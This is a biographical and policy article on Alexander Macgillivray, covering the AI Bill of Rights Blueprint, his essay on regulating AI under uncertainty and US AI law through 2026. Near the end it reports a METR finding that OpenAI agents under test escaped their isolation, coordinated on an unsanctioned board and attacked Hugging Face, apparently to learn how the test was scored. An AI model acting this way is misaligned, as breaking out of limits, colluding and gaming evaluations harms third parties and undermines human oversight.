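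In *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Hendrix, 2022), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the Blueprint, explained why it used the term "automated systems". He said that what people meant by AI in October 2022 might change by November, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

Alondra Nelson deserves the most credit for the Blueprint. A sociologist, she headed OSTP's Science and Society Division and was for a time the office's acting director. She led the Blueprint's drafting, public and interagency review, and adoption, according to *CAP's Alondra Nelson Praises OMB Guidance for Agencies on Use of AI*, from the Center for American Progress. Macgillivray said in 2023 that the CTO's office had led the development with Nelson's division. In *What We Don't Know About AI and What It Means for Policy* (2024), he describes himself more modestly as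 "part of the team that wrote the Blueprint".

The dates support a modest account of Macgillivray's role. Venkatasubramanian joined OSTP in May 2021, and Nelson set out the plan in an op-ed that October, two months before Macgillivray arrived. The team consulted companies, agencies, campaigners and a group of high school students, and held public sessions on subjects such as health and criminal justice.

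An automated hiring tool shows how the five protections work. Suppose a retailer buys software that scores applicants' résumés and recorded interviews, and a recruiter sees only the top-scoring fifth.

1. Safe and effective systems. The retailer should test before using the software whether high scorers actually do the job well, and should keep checking afterwards. The Blueprint's text, available in Digital Policy Alert's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), includes the possibility of not deploying a system at all. If the scores do not predict performance, the retailer should not use them.
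2. Protection from algorithmic discrimination. If the software learned from past hires who were mostly men, it may mark down a women's sports team on a résumé. The retailer should compare the results for different groups, and correct the tool if it puts one of them at an unjustified disadvantage.
3. Data privacy. The software should collect only what the retailer needs to judge the application. It should not search an applicant's social media or keep the interview video indefinitely.
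4. Notice and explanation. Applicants should know that software will score them. A rejected applicant should be able to learn what lowered her score, such as a two-year gap in employment.
5. Human alternatives. An applicant should be able to opt out where appropriate, and reach a person who can fix a mistake. If she spent the two years caring for a parent, a recruiter could take that into account. HR Policy Association (2022), which represents large employers, noted that the Blueprint treats employment as an area of particular concern here.

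A good product counsel would raise most of these steps while the team was still designing the tool. But that lawyer works for the retailer, whereas the Blueprint starts from the interests of the applicant, who isn't involved in the design.

The Blueprint gave the applicant no new rights that she could enforce. She could still sue under existing discrimination law, but that law has gaps. Alex Engler, a Brookings Institution researcher, pointed out to Hendrix that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, could pursue employers that used a hiring tool but not the vendor that made it. Venkatasubramanian replied that the Labor Department could also set conditions for companies with federal contracts.

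The Blueprint was weaker still on policing. The blog A Future Worth Thinking About objected that it repeatedly makes allowances for law enforcement, the military and intelligence agencies. Venkatasubramanian acknowledged part of the problem, saying that police often use investigative software long before a case reaches court, so the software escapes the scrutiny courts give to evidence.

### "Happening right now"

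Macgillivray defended this approach on 6 March 2023 at State of the Net, an internet policy conference in Washington. Public discussion of AI was then full of warnings of "robots taking over the world", as he put it, and of chatbots that seemed to have feelings. But he said other harms "are happening right now." The White House text of the speech gives three examples: AI unjustly rejecting women's job applications, automated systems falsely accusing students of cheating, and algorithms denying Black Americans lifesaving health care.

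He offered no figures or cases for any of them. In his 2024 essay he described the health care example more carefully, writing that AI systems had underestimated Black patients' needs. This is closer to the best-known research, which found that a widely used algorithm gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. The speech makes a good case for acting on present harms, but these examples cannot show that more distant dangers aren't real.

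A year later his successor spoke at the same conference and reported progress on two of the three examples. Mulligan (2024), in *Keynote With The White House's Deirdre Mulligan*, said the health department had orders to write a plan on AI and discrimination, and that the EEOC had published advice for employers and made hiring software an enforcement priority. She did not mention the students. Most of this was planning and guidance, so it did not yet show that fewer applicants or patients were being harmed.

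MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that Macgillivray also used the speech to recruit. He said the government needed more AI experts, "even lawyers". He joked that one advantage of government work over journalism was that no chatbot had yet tried to steal a federal employee's spouse.

### Research computing and the AI companies

The CTO's team also housed the National AI Initiative Office, which coordinates federal AI work. In January 2023, a task force that OSTP led with the National Science Foundation published a plan for a National AI Research Resource, which would give academic researchers the computing power and data that large companies already had. The task force estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. The CTO's office could promote the plan but not fund it. The foundation opened a smaller pilot in January 2024, after Macgillivray had left.

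On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris and other officials met the chief executives of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House. Data & Society lists the meeting in Macgillivray's portfolio. Five days later he told an audience at CSIS, a Washington think tank, that the "gold standard" for AI rules was to "stand the test of time". MeriTalk reported that he thought the Blueprint had done so, because it predated the boom in generative AI and its protections still held.

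He was right about the hiring tool, since an applicant has the same interest in a fair decision whatever software makes it. The five protections fit generative AI less well. For example, a woman whose face appears in a fake sexual image never dealt with the system that made it, so she had no chance to read a notice or opt out.

Macgillivray also helped prepare the voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made at the White House on 21 July 2023, but he had left six weeks earlier and was not involved in the final stage. The companies agreed, among other things, to let outside experts test their systems before release and to develop ways of marking AI-generated audio and images. The commitments had no enforcement mechanism of their own, and he later wrote that they "in no way obviate the need for broader regulation".

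His last day was 8 June 2023. Deirdre Mulligan, a Berkeley professor and privacy expert who had become a deputy US CTO that February, took over, according to FedScoop's *U.S. Principal Deputy CTO Alexander Macgillivray departs*. Biden had still not nominated a US CTO by August, Axios (2023) reported.

### Whether the Blueprint changed anything

The main criticism of the Blueprint is that it was not binding. Engler understood why people were tired of statements of AI principles but thought a White House statement was different, particularly one so detailed. He said the Trump administration had promoted AI energetically but had never addressed its risks to civil liberties as broadly as the Blueprint did.

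Beginning in October 2023, Lage, Pruitt and Arnold searched the public records of the 15 federal departments for mentions of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and for work that matched its principles (*Who Followed the Blueprint?*, 2024). Only Commerce, Labor, State, Treasury and Veterans Affairs had mentioned it by name. Twelve departments, including those five, had done work in line with at least one principle since the Blueprint was published.

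Lage and colleagues could not trace any of that work to the Blueprint with confidence. Some of it began before the Blueprint. The Commerce Department's standards institute, for instance, started work in July 2021 on the framework for managing AI risks that it published in January 2023. Treasury appointed an official for responsible AI to comply with a 2020 executive order. Public concern after the release of ChatGPT probably contributed too. In his State of the Net speech, Macgillivray had named four departments whose actions would advance the Blueprint's principles, and only one of them, Veterans Affairs, is among the five.

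The study is stronger evidence that the Blueprint had little visible effect than that it had no effect. Officials who used the Blueprint had no reason to cite it, and Lage and colleagues did not interview any officials and covered only the first year.

Stronger evidence came just after that year ended. In his executive order on AI of 30 October 2023, Biden told OMB to require safeguards for government AI that affects people's rights or safety, and named the Blueprint as one source for them. OMB's final memo, in March 2024, required agencies to assess the impact of such systems, test them in realistic conditions and monitor them. Nelson said that the administration had turned the blueprint "into a foundation". She and Mulligan had an interest in saying so, but the text of the order supports the claim.

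*Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2024) overstates the Blueprint's influence when it lists the European Union's AI Act among measures that "built on" it. The European Commission had proposed the act in April 2021, before the Blueprint was published.

### What remains in 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and OMB replaced the memo that April. The new memo kept much of the old one. OMB merged the "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories into a single "high-impact" category, defined by the same kinds of effects. Agencies must still report on impact assessments, monitoring and appeals for AI in that category.

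Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, examined how agencies applied the change. They matched entries in the government's public lists of its AI uses, which grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025. Of 272 uses that agencies had classed as rights-impacting or safety-impacting in 2024, 44 were not classed as high-impact a year later, so agencies no longer had to report their safeguards. For most of the 44, agencies gave no reason for the reclassification or only a stock sentence. Some of the reclassifications may have been correct, but the public cannot tell which.

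The other 228 uses stayed in the category, which formally kept much of the protection in place. Its effect in practice is harder to judge. Agencies reported established training for the people operating the system in fewer than one in five high-impact uses, and rarely explained how staff weighed its output against other evidence. The Blueprint contributed little to the lists, since they began with an order from Trump's first term.

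Neither memo would have helped the retailer's applicant, because both cover only the government's own use of AI. Some states and cities have gone further. In 2024, Colorado's legislature passed a law to give people notice and a chance to appeal when AI contributes to decisions such as hiring, though it later postponed the law. The law's protections closely resemble the Blueprint's, but legislators may not have taken them from it. In 2021, before the Blueprint existed, New York City passed a law requiring notice and bias audits for hiring software.

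State laws of this kind have faced opposition in Washington. In May 2025 the House passed a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing nearly all rules on AI, but Congress dropped it from the final bill, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*. Le, Marienthal and colleagues (2026) report in *White House Releases AI Legislative Recommendations* that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 to create a single federal standard to reduce the burden of competing state rules.

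## Writing after government: regulating AI under uncertainty

Macgillivray wrote on Twitter that he was "more than a little sad" to leave the White House in June 2023, according to MeriTalk's *U.S. Principal Deputy CTO Macgillivray Steps Down*. On 29 May 2024, he set out his views on AI regulation in an essay for Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security. He discussed the essay on Lawfare's podcast that July.

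Macgillivray argued that nobody knows what future AI systems will cost to build or how their abilities will develop. He concluded that lawmakers should avoid rules that depend on a single guess being right, act on harms they can already see, and expect to revise the rules often.

Macgillivray told Rozenshtein and colleagues that he wrote the essay because people in AI debates were talking past one another, relying on unstated assumptions. He had once asked a leader in the field why more computing power would keep producing better models. The man replied, in effect, that it always had, and asked why it would stop. Macgillivray had no better answer, and he said they were both guessing.

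### Cost and trajectory

By Macgillivray's figures, building a modern AI model from scratch in 2024 cost upwards of $100 million, and leading companies expected later models to cost billions and soon tens of billions. If those expectations were right, only a few organisations in a handful of countries could afford to compete, and AI would resemble nuclear weapons in how few could build it.

He cited Vicuna, a chatbot that a university-led team released in 2023, as evidence for the opposite future. The team spent only $300 to train a publicly available model further on ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online. They claimed that Vicuna performed nearly as well as the leading systems of the time. If any small group of good engineers can do this, AI will spread as easily as encryption software.

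The $300 covered only the last step, however. Meta had already paid to train LLaMA, the underlying model. It reported that training the version Vicuna used took about 135,000 hours of graphics chip time, which would have cost well over $100,000 to rent. Vicuna was also trained on answers from ChatGPT, which OpenAI had paid to build. Vicuna is therefore good evidence that a small team can follow the leaders cheaply while somebody else publishes a model to start from, but it gives little reason to think such a team could overtake them. Macgillivray asked, without answering, whether this kind of development could surpass the system it learned from and whether companies would keep publishing large models.

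Historically, developers who used more data and computing power got more capable models. OpenAI used an estimated 66 times as much computation to train GPT-4 as it had for GPT-3. Three more increases of that size would multiply the total by almost 300,000, and Macgillivray noted that the last could take up a large share of the world's computing power for a significant time. Either the growth would slow or researchers would find another method, as they often had when older approaches reached their limits.

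Particular abilities are harder still to forecast. Macgillivray's example was three-digit addition and subtraction, where models did no better than chance until they suddenly did much better. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) had disputed this kind of example in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They found that much of the suddenness came from all-or-nothing marking. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the improvement was smooth.

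Better measurement might therefore give a regulator some warning, but it would not be enough to establish when a model will be able to do something dangerous, because many real tasks are themselves all-or-nothing.

### Rules that do not depend on the answer

Some rules do depend on the answer. Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, about five times the estimate for GPT-4. Such a threshold makes sense if only enormous training runs produce powerful models. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which competed with leading models but, by most estimates, took much less computation to train than GPT-4.

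Macgillivray did not oppose measures aimed at the largest companies, and he had worked on one, the voluntary commitments of 2023. But he argued that such measures would be inadequate on their own if capable models became cheap. A ban on using biased software to reject tenants does not have this weakness, because it applies in the same way however many companies make the software.

This is why he gave so much weight to present harms. He added wrongful arrests and fake intimate images to the health care example from his 2023 speech. He also wanted a higher standard for AI in fields such as policing, housing and insurance. He called OMB's 2024 memo a good start, but complained that it left out some significant types of government activity.

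### The fuel economy analogy

Macgillivray's model for regulating under uncertainty was the fuel economy law of 1975. Congress set targets without knowing whether carmakers could meet them. The Department of Transportation worked out what was realistic and adjusted the standards, while the companies chose how to meet them, for example by making bodies lighter or engines smaller. Real-world fuel economy almost doubled between 1975 and 2022.

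For AI, he proposed that Congress write specific rights into law and give an agency such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) the money and powers to enforce them. The agency would work out detailed practices and benchmarks with companies and others, and change them as the technology changed. For example, Congress might give job applicants a right to an explanation when a retailer's software rejects them. The FTC would decide what counts as an adequate explanation, perhaps the two or three factors that lowered the applicant's score most, and the software company would decide how to produce it. If a new kind of model made those explanations unreliable, the FTC could raise the standard without waiting for Congress.

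The history of the car standards is less encouraging than this suggests. Macgillivray acknowledged that they stagnated from 1985 to 2011, partly because of politics. For several years from the mid-1990s, Congress used spending bills to stop the department from raising them. Meanwhile, buyers moved to sport utility vehicles and pickup trucks, which had a looser standard. In 2025 Congress reduced the fine for missing the targets to zero. An agency with the power to revise a rule may still not do so, and a 26-year delay would do far more harm in AI than it did in cars.

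Fuel economy is also easy to measure on a test track and report as one number, but no single number shows whether a hiring tool is fair. The same tool can pass one reasonable test of fairness and fail another, so an AI regulator would have to make contested choices that the Department of Transportation never faced.

### Whether uncertainty is a reason to wait

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and one of the podcast's two hosts, put it to Macgillivray that if nobody knows what AI will become, lawmakers don't know what they are regulating and might do better to wait until they do.

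Macgillivray replied that nobody can choose to leave AI unregulated. Copyright law already applies to it in some way, though courts have yet to decide how, and so does the American patchwork of privacy law. Lawmakers who wait are therefore choosing to keep the current rules. Those rules also include consumer protection law, which Macgillivray did not mention. In December 2023 the FTC used its existing powers to bar the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after the company's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

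Macgillivray's argument about copyright counters the view that waiting is neutral, but it doesn't show that new rules would be better than the old ones. For that, he drew on the psychology he had studied at Princeton.

He recalled an experiment in which people preferred X if they learned that A had happened, and also if they learned that B had happened, but preferred Y when they didn't know which it would be. He associated it with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman but wasn't sure. The description fits *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (1992), a study by Kahneman's long-time collaborator Amos Tversky and the Princeton psychologist Eldar Shafir.

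Tversky and Shafir asked students to imagine they had just taken a hard exam and could buy a very cheap holiday in Hawaii. The offer ended the next day. They could buy the holiday, turn it down, or pay a non-refundable $5 to hold the price until after the exam result came out.

| What the students knew | Bought the holiday | Paid $5 to wait | Turned it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| They had passed | 54% | 30% | 16% |
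| They had failed | 57% | 31% | 12% |
| The result was not out yet | 32% | 61% | 7% |

Most students who knew their result bought the holiday, whatever it was. Most of those who didn't know it paid to find out first, although for many of them the result would have made no difference. In 2021 Ziano and colleagues repeated the study with 890 participants and found the same pattern for the holiday, but not for a companion problem about gambling.

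Macgillivray worried that lawmakers would make the same mistake with AI. He wanted them to list what they would do under two different outcomes for AI, then adopt whatever appeared on both lists. His main example was a federal privacy law.

The experiment supports only the measures that appear on both lists. Suppose Congress is considering licences for AI developers. If each model costs billions to build, a licensing office would deal with a few wealthy companies. If a graduate student can build one for $300, the office would be overwhelmed or would shut the student out. The decision depends on what a model costs to build, so paying to find out is sensible.

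Rozenshtein suggested that government put less effort into regulating AI itself for now and more into being able to regulate it later, through transparency rules, better procurement and more expert staff. Macgillivray agreed that these measures were necessary, because they would reveal sooner which future was arriving, but he denied that everything was uncertain. Many harms were already well documented, and he saw no reason to wait to address them.

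### Small firms, free speech and weaker agencies

The other host, Matt Perault, had read draft guidance on generative AI from the government's standards institute and found about 60 pages of tables. The guidance was voluntary, but he couldn't see how a small company would comply if it became mandatory. Perault has since become head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in such companies.

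Macgillivray's answer depended on the first of his two unknowns. If a single training run costs billions of dollars, anyone who can afford one can easily afford to comply, and the greater danger is that a few rich companies will dominate the market. He conceded that the problem is much harder if AI is cheap. He suggested matching the burden to how developers build a model or to its effect on people, so that nobody goes after a computer science student doing homework. This is sensible up to a point, but a three-person company can sell software that screens thousands of tenants. A rule based on effects would, probably rightly, put a heavy burden on that company.

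On free speech, Macgillivray pointed out that he hadn't been a lawyer "in an awfully long time". He rejected the view that the First Amendment protects everything about AI because code is speech, and also the view that it protects nothing. He expected laws against misinformation to run into particular trouble, and said people too often blame technology companies or Congress for a gap that the First Amendment creates.

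Court rulings soon supported him on both points. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI-generated election material. In May 2025 another federal judge, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined at that stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

The weakening of federal agencies is a more serious problem for his proposal, which relies on an agency that can move quickly. In June 2024, between the essay and the podcast, the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision ended the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges had deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Macgillivray thought agencies could no longer tell what standard a court would apply, and that this would make governing harder for either political party.

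The proposal can still work after that decision if Congress states the agency's powers explicitly, as the essay recommended. But Congress then has to foresee more of what the agency will need, which uncertainty makes difficult. The FTC has also become a less obvious choice since President Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. An agency that answers more directly to the president may change its rules with each election rather than in response to the technology.

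Macgillivray welcomed experiments by the states and said some of them had essentially taken up the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. He still thought the country needed a federal law, partly because without one the United States has little to discuss with other governments that are regulating AI.

### The two unknowns in late 2026

The industry leader who expected progress to continue has been right so far. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched *ARC-AGI-3*, which tests reasoning in unfamiliar game-like environments. People could solve all the environments, while the leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent with the standard setup and 100 percent with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

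These scores support Macgillivray's claim that abilities can arrive abruptly. He had considered slow progress possible but had not predicted it, so the scores don't refute him, though they make slow progress a weaker basis for policy than it was in 2024. They also show how fast "iterative" regulation would have to be, since a regulator that reviewed its rules once a year could have missed the whole rise.

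On cost, both of his futures have partly come true. A few companies build the strongest models, while other developers, especially in China, release models that anyone can download but that are some months behind. Amazon released a downloadable model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. The Rundown AI reports in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026) that Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 percent.

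That is the cost of using the model, and Amazon has far more resources than a small team with $300. Still, a dangerous ability that appears first in a closely guarded model may appear in a downloadable one within a year. Rules for the leading companies can provide some time, but as Macgillivray warned, they can't be the whole policy.

### Present harms and dangerous abilities

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), the independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

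Rules aimed at present harms would have done little to prevent the damage AI agents did to Hugging Face. Notice and a human alternative would have helped the company as little as they help a woman shown in a fake image. The Blueprint called for testing before deployment, but the agents did this damage during a test.

Existing law was relevant, as Macgillivray would have expected. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, the Los Angeles Times (November 2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, which is tolerable for a break-in at a company and useless for a catastrophe. Macgillivray listed new bioweapons among the possible risks, yet his method of watching what happens and then revising the rules works only if society can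 recover from the first mistake.

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published nine days before his essay, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) argued for acting earlier because some harms could be irreversible and governments take too long to build institutions after a danger becomes obvious. They proposed requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain abilities and relax if progress slows.

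This rule largely resolves the conflict with Macgillivray because it doesn't depend on a forecast. If models never become able to help design a weapon, the strict requirements never apply. But somebody has to be able to detect the ability in time, so the transparency and expert staff Rozenshtein calls for are essential. The test for that ability is the weak point, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

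Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on the most advanced models by 4 December 2026, and none had become law. Transformer (December 2026) compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and each would leave stronger state laws in place. They differ in how much they would demand:

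- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast abilities grow.

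The SAFE AI Act fits the Hugging Face attack best. Approval before release might not have covered agents that were still being tested, but evaluators inside the company might have noticed the message board, and Hugging Face would have had a clearer claim for damages. However, most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months, more than twice as long as models took to master ARC-AGI-3.

All three proposals are closer to Bengio and colleagues' priorities than to Macgillivray's. None of the provisions that Transformer describes would give the rejected job applicant an explanation or an appeal. Congress could pass both one of these bills and a law on individual rights, since neither would replace the other.

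### Online presence and current roles

Macgillivray has kept a personal blog since 2002, where he has written about copyright, internet policy and his own programming projects. It is called bricoleur, French for someone who makes things from whatever is at hand. The Berkman Klein Center refers readers to the blog for more about him, and Just Security also lists his Twitter account, @amac.

Much of his recent public work has been in trust and safety. He helped found the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), which later announced that he had joined its board. He was still on the board in August 2026, according to TSPA's *Our Board*. He has left the board of Data & Society but remains an adviser to it.
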